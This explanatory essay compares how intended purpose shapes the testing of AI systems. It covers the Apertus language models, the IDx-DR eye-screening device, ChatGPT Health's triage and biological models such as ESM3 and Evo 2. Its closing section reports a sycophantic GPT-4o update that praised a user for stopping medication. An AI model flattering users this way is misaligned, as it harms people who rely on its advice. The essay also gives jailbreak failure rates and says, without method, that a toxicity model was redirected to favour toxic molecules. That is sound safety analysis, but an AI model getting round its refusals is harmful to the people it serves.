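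The extra attention helped with Romansh, which the Apertus models translated better than Llama 3.3, a Meta model the same size as the larger Apertus (70 billion parameters). But on SwitzerlandQA, the Apertus team's own test of Swiss regional knowledge, Llama 3.3 scored 74.3% and the larger Apertus 67.2%, even though Meta presumably did not design Llama with Swiss regions in mind. It seems that building a model for a specific purpose helps most where text is scarce, and that a generally stronger model can do better where the web already has plenty.

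Apertus was also weaker at maths and coding, where the larger model averaged 54.4 over six tests, compared with 74.3 for Llama 3.3. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most rival models had gone through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, a step they had not yet taken. Apertus 1.5 added that step, along with image and audio input and an optional mode in which the model reasons before answering. That mode raised the smaller model's maths scores by up to 20 points. The project's purpose had hardly changed between versions, so the earlier weakness was probably due more to unfinished work than to a decision that maths didn't matter.

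Some early users judged the first version of Apertus by the standards of a commercial chatbot. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that a few called it "unusable" within weeks, though downloads passed four million in a year. CSCS describes uses closer to the model's stated purpose. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents with Apertus to avoid depending on a commercial provider, and a Basel news outlet runs it on local machines to search years of parliamentary transcripts.

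### Safety tests and the languages they cover

Anyone who downloads an open model can train away its refusals, so the Apertus team tried to remove some dangerous material before training. Its classifiers rated web documents for toxicity in nine languages, and the team dropped the worst 5% in each. The team filtered for neither quality nor toxicity beyond the 20 languages with the most text, because the amount of available text drops so quickly after those. Most of the languages that set Apertus apart from other models therefore lack this safeguard.

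The team did not try to make Apertus resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and left that to whoever deploys the model. On HarmBench, an English test of harmful requests that includes jailbreaks, the larger Apertus model had a failure rate of 31.9%, compared with 38.8% for Llama 3.3. The rate was only 8.0% for the 22-billion-parameter version of EuroLLM, another fully open multilingual model. EuroLLM may also refuse more innocent requests, which HarmBench doesn't measure, but its result suggests that openness and support for many languages don't by themselves make a model comply so often. Apertus's rate owes more to the team's view that deployers should provide the protection.

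Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the Apertus models' abilities in 94 languages. Four of their five safety benchmarks are in English only. The fifth, LinguaSafe, covers 12 languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Czech and Thai. None of the five covers German, French, Italian or Romansh, the national languages of Switzerland, which funded the models.

Intended use can't explain this, since Swiss users were intended users. The team used existing benchmarks to test safety, but wrote SwitzerlandQA in all four national languages and English to test knowledge. Effort may explain part of the difference, because a program can mark SwitzerlandQA's multiple-choice answers, while deciding whether a free-form answer is harmful takes more work.

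Staff also tested risky requests by hand, including requests for propaganda in languages with little training text. Apertus's purpose makes this misuse more likely, since a model that writes fluently in a neglected language is useful to propagandists as well as to the people who speak it. Staff found room for improvement but nothing they thought should delay the release. The manual checks for version 1.5 cover nine subjects, including harmful health advice, offensive hacking and child sexual abuse.

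### Why English safety work doesn't simply carry over

Apertus's LinguaSafe scores are surprisingly even across languages. Averaged over the benchmark's five categories of harm, the larger model scored 48.8 in English and between 46.6 and 48.9 in the other 11 languages (lower is better). Earlier research gave reason to expect a better score in English. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four widely used models and found that safety training in English only partly carried over to other languages. *MPO* (2025) tested three open models in six languages on 100 safety questions machine-translated from English, and found that the models' preference for safe answers was much weaker in languages with fewer resources.

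Apertus may have avoided the gap by learning from so many languages. Or it may have had so little safety training in English that it was hardly any safer in English than in other languages. The scores fit both explanations, because a model that is equally unsafe in every language would also show no gap.

Translating the safety training has a poor record as a remedy. *The Language Barrier* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers translated a standard set of human preferences into several languages and trained a model on each. Harmful answers became rarer after training in high-resource languages, but there was little or no improvement after training in low-resource ones. The researchers also found that models followed instructions poorly in low-resource languages, which made their answers less relevant. This is a problem for a project like Apertus, because as a model gets better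 at a neglected language, its harmful answers in that language may become more useful to the person asking.

Most of the research that such a project could borrow from is about English. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) makes this point, noting that the world has over 7,000 languages. A 2025 review of multilingual safety research by Yong, Ermis and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), refers to the "language gap" in its title. A later review of 50 studies, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), found that safety methods are still largely designed for high-resource languages, and that benchmarks rely heavily on translation and often miss culture-specific harms. The review included only studies written in English, so it may have missed local work.

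Developers of English chatbots can download an existing safety benchmark, but a developer who wants to serve Yoruba speakers may have to pay for training data and then write a benchmark with the speakers' help. BigScience had a workable rule for the data, which required three fluent speakers to take responsibility before a new language could join the list. Neither BigScience nor the Apertus team made a safety test a condition for adding a language.

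## Medical AI with a fixed purpose and with an open one

Makers of medical devices have less freedom than BigScience or the Apertus team, who could add a language without testing whether the model was safe in it. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new kind of diagnostic software must say what the software is for and provide evidence that it works for that purpose. Chatbots answer medical questions too, but the law treats them differently if their makers describe them as something other than medical devices.

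### IDx-DR and its statement of use

IDx-DR is a program that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which high blood sugar damages the retina. Early treatment can save a patient's sight, but fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). IDx, the Iowa company that made the program, wanted it to work in an ordinary doctor's practice. A member of staff photographs both eyes, and the software tells the doctor either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in 12 months. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI diagnostic system in any field of medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised for use without a specialist reviewing the images.

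Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the statement of intended use from the FDA's records. Health care providers may use the program to automatically detect "more than mild" retinopathy in "adults diagnosed with diabetes who have not been previously diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy", and only with one camera, the Topcon NW400. Each term corresponds to a choice in the trial that Abràmoff and colleagues ran in 2017:

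| Term in the statement | What the trial did |
|---|---|
| Health care providers | Ten primary care practices took part. Their own staff, who had never photographed an eye before, took the pictures after four hours of training. |
| Automatically | The software's own result counted, and no doctor could correct it. |
| More than mild | Experts counted level 35 or above on a standard severity scale, or swelling of the central retina, in either eye. |
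| Adults | The 900 participants were 22 to 84 years old. |
| Diagnosed with diabetes | Participants had to meet recognised diagnostic criteria. |
| Not previously diagnosed with retinopathy | The trial sought people with no known retinopathy and no symptoms. |
| Topcon NW400 | Staff took every picture for the software with this camera. |

Eight participants did not finish the procedures. For another 73, either the experts had no complete reading or the software gave no result because the pictures were too poor. Of the remaining 819 people, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software found 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 people without it, a specificity of 89.5%. The trial's main figures, a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, come from a statistical model. The specificity is adjusted for a change during the trial, when recruiters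 began to look for people with high blood sugar to find enough cases.

By the same numbers, the software would have referred 238 people to a specialist, 65 of them unnecessarily. It would have told 581 people to come back in a year, including 25 who had the disease. It did better on retinopathy severe enough to threaten sight, finding 37 of 38 cases.

IDx had discussed its targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity with the FDA beforehand. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be somewhat below the target. Formally, the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and kept IDx away from the results until the end.

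An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of images, meaning it missed 3% of cases. In the trial, which tested the software in its intended setting, it missed about four times that share. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to pictures taken by novices and partly to a stricter comparison, because the experts in the trial saw a wider area of each eye.

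### Who and what the statement leaves out

The statement excludes many people who might want this test. When the FDA (2018) announced the decision, it told doctors not to use IDx-DR on patients with blurred vision, floaters or persistent loss of sight, or on anyone who had had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. Pregnant women should not have the test either, because retinopathy can progress very quickly during pregnancy.

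The statement also excludes every other eye disease. The label warns that IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma, although people with diabetes may be at higher risk of it. In the trial, 11 participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software referred only five of them. It referred 13 of the 26 people who had drusen (deposits under the retina) or related damage, both possible signs of macular degeneration. A specialist might have noticed these signs in the others, who would have been told to come back in a year based on the software's result.

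Abràmoff and colleagues give a medical reason for leaving out glaucoma and macular degeneration. There was good evidence that early detection helps patients with retinopathy, but not yet for patients with the other two diseases. A narrow purpose can therefore reflect what doctors know about the benefits of screening, as well as what a company can afford to test.

The FDA then wrote a regulation for this type of software, which appears in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*. The maker must analyse the hazards, provide clinical data that support the stated use, and measure how much the results vary between users and cameras. The label must warn against screening for other conditions. Some safeguards are built into the product, such as rejecting images that are too poor to assess. Others depend on a doctor reading the label, and American doctors may legally use an authorised device in ways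 its label doesn't cover.

Actual use has also spread beyond the setting of the American trial. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* reports that researchers in Karlsburg, Germany, used the program on patients admitted to a specialised diabetes centre. The trial's figures may not apply to these patients, who were ill enough to be in hospital.

### AI devices and children

IDx-DR's evidence matches its label unusually well. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, examined all 952 AI devices in the FDA's database as of November 2024. Only 23 came through the same route as IDx-DR, which is for new kinds of device. Another 925 came through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and often does not need a new trial on patients.

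The labels are often vague too. Of the 948 devices with a statement of use, 565 had labels that did not mention age. Only 42 labels specifically included patients under 18, and none of those was for eye disease. Another 102 covered all ages in general terms. The FDA's device centre counts everyone under 22 as a child, which probably explains why IDx tested its software on people aged 22 and over.

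A device can be labeled for children without having been tested on them. Boston Children's Hospital's *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven’t been tested in children* describes a study in which Ryan Brewster, Florence Bourgeois and colleagues read the approval documents of 876 devices and found 149 with labels that included children. That count presumably includes devices labeled for all ages. According to *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, the makers of 28 of the 149 devices reported validation data that included children, 22 devices had been validated only on adults, and there was no information about the other 99.

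A medical device built for adults can fail badly on children. Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the label* (2026) cites a program developed to assess thyroid lumps in adults. In children its specificity was 36%, so it raised a false alarm for nearly two-thirds of those without the disease.

Intended use explains some of this gap, since many of these devices were meant for adults. Bourgeois also points to the small market and the extra cost and paperwork of studies in children. Zapotoczny and colleagues add that training data are scarce, partly because doctors avoid exposing children to radiation. The rules on device labels, unlike those on drug labels, contain no instructions about age. A company can therefore leave age off the label, and doctors then can't tell whether the company had children in mind.

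Groups other than children are also missing from the evidence. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the devices authorised by December 2025 to a registered trial. Almost all of these trials excluded children, and five of the 12 on heart devices excluded pregnant women. Only nine reported results for any subgroup of patients. The true number of trials is probably higher, because they found them through links in FDA summaries, which can be incomplete. Trials of the three devices in the title measured whether patients fared better. This is a stricter test than IDx-DR's trial, which measured accuracy and did not follow patients to see whether they kept their sight.

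### How OpenAI made health a target

People began asking chatbots about their health without waiting for a medical product. In January 2026, Axios reported that 40 million people were using ChatGPT this way (*40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care*, 2026). OpenAI had by then made health one of its target tasks. In May 2025 it published HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 conversations about health. Working with the company, 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the answers.

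Each HealthBench conversation ends with a message that the tested model must answer. A second model, GPT-4.1, then checks the answer against the doctors' criteria for that conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the score is

(points for all the criteria met) ÷ (total of the positive points available).

In an invented example, a man describes chest pain, and the doctors have written four criteria for grading the answer. It earns 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 5 for explaining why and 3 for using plain language, but loses 8 for saying the pain is probably harmless. An answer that explains the danger in plain language but never mentions an ambulance scores 8 out of 18, or 44%. If it also says the pain is probably harmless, it scores zero.

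This is much closer to what users want than a multiple-choice medical exam, and the negative points discourage dangerous answers. But the headline result is an average over all the conversations. Emergency referrals are one of seven themes, which include handling uncertainty and asking for missing information, so a model can offset poor emergency advice by doing well elsewhere. OpenAI also generated most of the conversations with language models, and doctors wrote others to find weaknesses, so they aren't a sample of what people ask ChatGPT.

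HealthBench appeared about eight months before OpenAI launched a health product, which suggests that the company's plans were part of the reason for the benchmark. Another possible reason is that measurement had become easier. Marking thousands of free-form answers against thousands of criteria would have been very expensive before language models could do it. The benchmark came after demand had grown and marking had become cheaper, so its timing can't distinguish between the two explanations.

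ChatGPT Health launched on 7 January 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes it as a separate part of ChatGPT for health and wellness. In July the company began offering it to adults across the United States, who can connect their medical records and Apple Health data, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). CBINEWS's *OpenAI推出ChatGPT健康功能，次日即被诉要求下架* (2026), a Chinese trade report on the launch, adds that hundreds of doctors helped build it by writing realistic scenarios and scoring criteria.

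Free users got GPT-5.5 Instant, and paying users got a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that the free model performed about as well as its frontier models on OpenAI's own health tests (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). If so, making health a target also helped people who pay nothing, though OpenAI designed both the training and the tests.

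### Independent tests of its triage

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. In February 2026, doctors at Mount Sinai in New York published the first independent test of ChatGPT Health's triage, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests. They varied each version in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or sex, or by having a friend play down the symptoms, which produced 960 responses.

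ChatGPT Health had to choose among four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three doctors decided which answers were correct. Where only one answer was acceptable, the chatbot got 93% of the "within weeks" cases and 77% of the "24 to 48 hours" cases right. When the patient could safely stay at home, it got only 35% right, and its mistake was usually to recommend a doctor's appointment. In emergencies, it told patients to wait in 33 of 64 responses (52%).

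Many news reports repeated the last figure, but those 64 responses cover only two conditions. One was a worsening asthma attack, and the other was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The chatbot's advice was not urgent enough in this many responses:

| Condition | With test results | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
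| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Most of the failures therefore come from one asthma patient. The explanations show that the chatbot identified carbon dioxide building up in the patient's blood, a sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested the chatbot on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and it made no such mistake in 128 responses. Pooling these with the other 64 responses would have lowered the failure rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often real users get bad advice in an emergency, because the researchers chose the mix of cases. IDx-DR's figures are easier to interpret because its statement of use defines a population and the trial recruited from it, whereas nobody has defined such a population for a chatbot that takes any question.

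The lack of a defined use also makes it harder to test for unfairness. Raman, Shen and colleagues point out in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that comparisons between groups usually assume a clear use. They want companies to disclose whom they serve, and those closest to the users to run the tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race, but their data are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients from 8 points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients.

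OpenAI replied that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations with several turns and was still in limited release, according to Medical Economics. The first point is a fair criticism of the method, because Ramaswamy and colleagues told the chatbot to pick a letter, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. They acknowledge that this leaves out the more conditional advice an ordinary conversation might produce.

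In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format mattered. In a first experiment, they used their own asthma case to test five models. Three of the models each recommended emergency care in at most 6 of 25 attempts when they had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when they could answer in their own words.

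In their second experiment, however, they ran the 60 Mount Sinai cases on six models, and free answers were slightly worse overall, with 78.7% correct compared with 81.8% in the original format. In the four emergency cases, the models' advice was not urgent enough in 17% of responses in the original format and 50% of free answers. But all the free answers graded as not urgent enough recommended same-day care, which the scale had no category for and the graders counted as "24 to 48 hours". Many also told the patient to go to hospital if some further sign appeared.

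These results make the 52% figure look unreliable, but they don't show that the product is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia, and same-day care may still be too slow for someone whose breathing is failing. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested ordinary chatbots and found lower rates of under-triage on questions about breathing and lung problems. In high-risk cases the rate was 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. Both the models and the questions differed from those in the Mount Sinai study, so the lower rates can't be attributed to progress alone.

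All three studies used written cases instead of patients looking for help. The results of IDx-DR's trial included mistakes made by novice camera operators, whereas the Mount Sinai test gave the chatbot tidy descriptions written by doctors. Real patients leave things out and sometimes ignore good advice, but they can answer follow-up questions.

Intended use doesn't explain the triage failures very well, because triage was an intended use and was tested. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that OpenAI designed the product to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", and HealthBench tests emergency referrals. The asthma case suggests that the test covered obvious emergencies better than ones that develop gradually, though only OpenAI could check this. The Mount Sinai team also found that crisis messages for suicidal users appeared inconsistently.

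### How legal duties follow the stated purpose

Under American law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, treatment, mitigation or prevention of disease. In its launch statement, OpenAI used two of these terms to say that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). IDx, which claimed to detect a disease, had to run a trial, but a company that offers to help people understand their health may not have to, even if some of its users ask whether they have that same disease.

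The FDA judges a maker's intent from advertising, design and the circumstances of sale, as well as from the official wording, so a disclaimer alone does not determine whether a product is a medical device. The agency could classify a product as a device if it tells people how soon to see a doctor. As of March 2026, though, it had not authorised any device based on a large language model, according to Zapotoczny and colleagues.

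The EU's AI Act also starts from the purpose the provider states. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for the triage of emergency patients and many medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it and arrange human oversight. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed these duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

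Both systems have rules on foreseeable misuse, but these apply mostly to products that are already regulated. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks from misuse that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". When the FDA clears a device through the 510(k) route, it can require a warning on the label if people are likely to use the device for an unintended purpose that could cause harm. Neither rule makes a general chatbot a medical product merely because people predictably ask it medical questions. In Europe, a hospital that adapts such a chatbot for emergency triage can become subject to the provider's duties because it has changed the chatbot's intended purpose.

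This gives companies a reason to describe a product vaguely. If IDx had called its software a tool for learning about your eyes, it might have avoided a trial, but it would have had trouble persuading doctors to rely on the result. A consumer chatbot doesn't need doctors' approval, so its maker loses less by adding a disclaimer.

Courts may change that calculation. CBINEWS reports that Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI the day before the July launch. He alleges that an older model, GPT-4o, played down his symptoms and persuaded him to put off treatment for about six weeks, until he nearly died of a blood clot in his lungs. He has asked the court to halt ChatGPT's health feature until an independent audit shows it is safe. OpenAI denies the allegations and says ChatGPT is not a doctor and should not replace medical care.

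### What a narrow purpose costs

When a medical product has a narrow purpose, testers can measure how often it is wrong and for which patients. Because IDx made a specific claim, the FDA could set targets for it, and a failed trial could have kept the software off the market. A doctor who reads the results knows roughly how many cases the software misses and which patients to send elsewhere.

The drawback of a fixed purpose is that the product helps with very little. IDx needed 900 people to test one question about one disease. The Mount Sinai scenarios covered 21 areas of medicine, and testing one question in each area with trials of the same size would take 18,900 people. Nobody could run such a trial for every possible question before releasing a chatbot, and people without a doctor would lose something if OpenAI had to switch off every answer it hadn't tested. Someone with both diabetes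 and glaucoma might learn more from a chatbot that mentions glaucoma than from a very accurate test that doesn't check for it.

Narrow claims don't guarantee good evidence either, as the devices with no stated age limit show. A precise claim and a test that can stop a release together protect patients, and an open product can have both for its most dangerous uses. Ramaswamy and colleagues similarly ask companies to show that such tools are safe in emergencies before offering them widely. HealthBench already has a separate theme for emergency referrals, so OpenAI could require a model to reach a minimum score on it, regardless of its other results. OpenAI would first need to add more cases like the asthma patient's, in which the danger builds slowly.

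## Drug and genome models whose makers planned only for beneficial use

Even thorough testing of a product's intended use misses some risks. A small drug company found one in 2021, when a conference organiser asked how software like its own could do harm.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses machine learning to search for new medicines. One of its programs proposes molecules and marks down those it predicts to be toxic. A Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak about the misuse of AI in drug discovery at a conference on technologies that might affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. To prepare, the company's scientists changed the program to favour toxic molecules instead. Within hours, the program had generated thousands of candidates that it predicted to be highly dangerous, according to King's College London's *Artificial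 intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

Nobody made any of the molecules. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues from outside the company published an account in 2022 but withheld details of the method. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug research, points out that the exercise showed how easily someone could redirect such a program, though the real toxicity of the molecules it suggested remains unknown. Within weeks of the account, von Csefalvay's *A different shade of grey* (2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and added that the world already has enough such weapons. That objection concerns how much danger the program adds, and doesn't explain why a company that worked on toxicity every day had never thought about misuse.

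### Why tests of the intended use missed the risk

Urbina and his colleagues wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us," and called themselves naive. They had associated security with laboratories that handle pathogens or toxic chemicals, whereas they worked mostly on computers. Even their projects on Ebola and neurotoxins had not alarmed them. They also said that scientists in their field aren't trained to consider misuse, and that machine-learning research doesn't require them to.

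The drug company cared about toxicity and had built models specifically to predict it, so its oversight differed from the one in the invented chatbot decision, where personal advice had a weight of zero. The company needed those predictions to avoid harming patients, but they could also guide someone who wanted to cause harm. A test of the intended use might compare predicted with measured toxicity, or count how many of the proposed medicines were safe. A program that did better on such a test would also be more useful to a poisoner, but the score would show only the improvement.

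A test that blocked the launch of every program good at predicting toxicity wouldn't have helped either, because it would have blocked the ones that best protected patients. To find the risk, someone had to ask who else might want the program and what they would do with it. ISO/IEC's guide has developers ask this near the start, before they look for hazards.

Urbina and colleagues proposed remedies that mostly concern people and access, because the company couldn't remove the ability without spoiling the product. King's College London lists several, including a hotline for reporting suspicious work, more ethics training for students, and offering models through an API, which gives the developer some control over their use. In a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins adds a waiting list like the one OpenAI once used for GPT-3. He also wants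 researchers to weigh benefits and risks before they start, and asks whether his own team should have done its exercise at all. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* similarly argues for early review of biological models, since the same design ability can serve treatment or harm.

### What the makers of ESM3 and Evo 2 left out

Developers of some biological models can remove much of the dangerous knowledge and keep most of what their users need. The company EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 on billions of natural proteins, and the model can propose new ones. The launch announcement, Biohub's *ESM3*, lists medicine, biological research and clean energy as uses, and commits the developers to assessing the risks of their models before public release. The largest version has 98 billion parameters. The company offered access to ESM3 through an API, and in 2024 it also released ESM3-open,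 a much smaller version, for researchers to download.

Like BigScience with BLOOM, EvolutionaryScale couldn't monitor how people used a downloaded model, so it took precautions during training. According to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on an official US list of dangerous agents and toxins. The filter removed 10.6 million sequences, a small number compared with the 2.78 billion natural proteins the model trained on. The company also removed 14% of the keywords that users could give the model to describe a protein's function, because they were linked to viruses or toxins.

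To measure the effect, the developers trained a second version with the same computing power but no filter. They had both versions predict how mutations would change a protein, and compared the predictions with laboratory results. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the model ranked the mutations perfectly, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance.

| Proteins | Laboratory datasets | Correlation without filter | Correlation with filter |
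|---|---|---|---|
| Viral | 28 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Other | 189 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

With the filter, the model predicted viral proteins only about as well as a simple table showing how often one amino acid replaces another in nature. Its performance on other proteins hardly dropped. The company also showed the model and its risk tests to outside scientists, who agreed unanimously that the benefits of release greatly outweighed the risks.

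The Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a DNA model, in 2025. They trained it on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from all domains of life, and anyone can download the model, its code and its training data. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report that they left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, to avoid spreading the ability to design viruses that cause human disease. They kept viruses that infect bacteria.

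They had made the same exclusion for an earlier model, Evo 1. After its publication, outside experts warned that people might use such open models in ways the developers hadn't anticipated, and Brixi and colleagues worked with those experts on the precautions for Evo 2.

They checked the result in three ways. Evo 2 predicted the DNA of the excluded viruses poorly. Its scores did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations in proteins from viruses that infect people. When testers tried to make it generate such proteins, the output was effectively random.

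These checks suggest that Evo 2 is weak on human viruses, but they can't show how much of the weakness the exclusion caused. To measure that, the team would have needed to train a version with the viruses included, like EvolutionaryScale's unfiltered model. Doing so would have been expensive and would have created the model the team wanted to avoid.

The exclusion was also broader than its stated purpose required. The team was worried about human disease, but the rule makes Evo 2 less helpful even to researchers whose work has little to do with that danger, such as a crop scientist studying a cassava virus. However, a broad rule is easier to apply and leaves less room for mistakes about which viruses might matter.

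### The dispute over data exclusion

Supporters of data exclusion argue that it does very little harm to most legitimate users. The best evidence comes from Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. They trained protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data, all for the same number of steps. Larger models generally predicted the effects of mutations better. The filtered models gained 99% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only about 36% as much on viral proteins, though the uncertainty around the second figure is wide.

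People who study viruses lose much more when viral data is excluded. Biohub describes how BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted an earlier ESM model to look for worrying variants of the COVID virus. The adapted model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* reports that LucaVirus, a model trained on viruses, did better on viral tasks than general models, including Evo 2. The models differ in design as well as data, so the exclusion may explain only part of the difference.

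A model intended for virologists can hardly exclude viral data. *Protein Set Transformer* was built for research on viruses, and its makers considered misuse before publishing but kept the viral data. They judged the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. One may disagree with that judgement, since a small share of a large collection could still matter. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals would have had a similar problem if it had excluded toxicity data, because a drug program without such data is dangerous to patients.

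Critics doubt that the protection lasts once a developer has released a model openly. Maiwald and colleagues found that exclusion is not durable on its own, because further training can restore the lost ability. Scale AI calls it a useful first step that needs other defences. Supporters and critics can both be right about the same model, because supporters are mostly describing how exclusion affects what ordinary users can do, while critics are mostly describing how it affects a determined adversary.

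In practice, developers have to decide whether to release a model openly at all. An API gives the developer more control, as it did for OpenAI with InstructGPT, but researchers depend on the company for access and can't freely inspect or adapt the model. EvolutionaryScale used both approaches and chose a small, filtered model for open release. Brixi and colleagues openly released even their largest model, so they had to rely more on the exclusion.

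Makers sometimes leave data out of a model's training for technical reasons rather than for safety. *GENERator* (2025) describes a genome model whose makers also left out viruses, along with bacteria and other organisms whose cells have no nucleus. These genomes are organised differently, and viruses are hard to model separately because they depend heavily on the cells they infect. Someone who looked only at the training data might mistake the omission for a safeguard. The reason for it could matter later, because the makers describe modelling viruses together with their hosts as a promising direction, whereas a team that had left viruses out for safety would still have a reason to do so after the modelling problem was solved.

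### How many biological models have a safeguard

ESM3-open and Evo 2 are exceptions in having documented safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, of which only 3.2% had any. The share was 95% among the frontier language models in the sample, which developers now routinely test for dangerous biological abilities before release, and 1.4% among the rest.

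Judging by the percentages, about 17 of the more specialised models, out of more than 1,170, had a safeguard. About six of those 17 had filtered training data. More had safety methods applied after the main training, and hardly any had checks on requests or answers during use, which is the usual method for frontier language models.

Epoch AI searched academic databases for the models, which returned about 34,000 results, and used language models to select the relevant papers and extract the details. It counted any measure developers took to reduce harm, such as restricting access, filtering harmful outputs or removing dangerous sequences from the training data, but did not judge whether the measures worked. Staff checked every reported safeguard by hand but reviewed only 72 of the models in full. They would have caught most safeguards that were reported wrongly but fewer of those that were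 missed, so the true share of models with safeguards may be somewhat higher.

Some of the 97% of models without safeguards may not need any. Nearly half the models are for protein engineering or small-molecule design, and the survey did not sort models by how much harm they could do. It is more worrying that only 3% of the models had a documented risk assessment or a test for risky abilities. Without either, an outsider can't tell whether the developers judged their model harmless or never considered its risks.

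Intended use explains part of this. Universities produce most of these models, usually for a particular scientific task, and a team that wants to predict how proteins fold has little reason to think about weapons. But ignorance is a weaker excuse than it was in 2021, because the Urbina paper got a lot of attention. Ekins lists coverage by the BBC, *The Economist* and the *Washington Post*. Epoch AI's sample begins two and a half years after the paper appeared. Some protein researchers may have thought a warning about drug chemistry didn't apply to them, just as the drug researchers had once assumed of warnings about pathogens.

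Developers who do want to check their models may not know how. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* notes that the industry has no common approach to evaluating such models for risk. A university group would have to design its own tests and find biosecurity experts, probably without extra funding. The companies behind frontier language models have more money and staff for testing, and more to lose from a scandal.

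A few developers could influence many models, because about one in five of those in the survey was built from an existing model. The most common starting point was the ESM-2 family of protein models, with 58 descendants. The developers of such a model can't foresee everything that others will build on it, but they can decide what it learns and publish what they find about its risks. A small team adapting the model for one protein task could then start from that assessment.

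## ChatGPT and the personal advice it was not tested for

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals missed a risk because nobody there had thought of it. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had been discussing sycophancy for some time when the company released a sycophantic version of ChatGPT in April 2025. Sycophancy is a tendency to flatter users and agree with them whatever they say. It matters most when people ask about their own lives, because a chatbot that praises every plan will also praise the dangerous ones.

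The update changed GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies users reported. One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. It also praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release.

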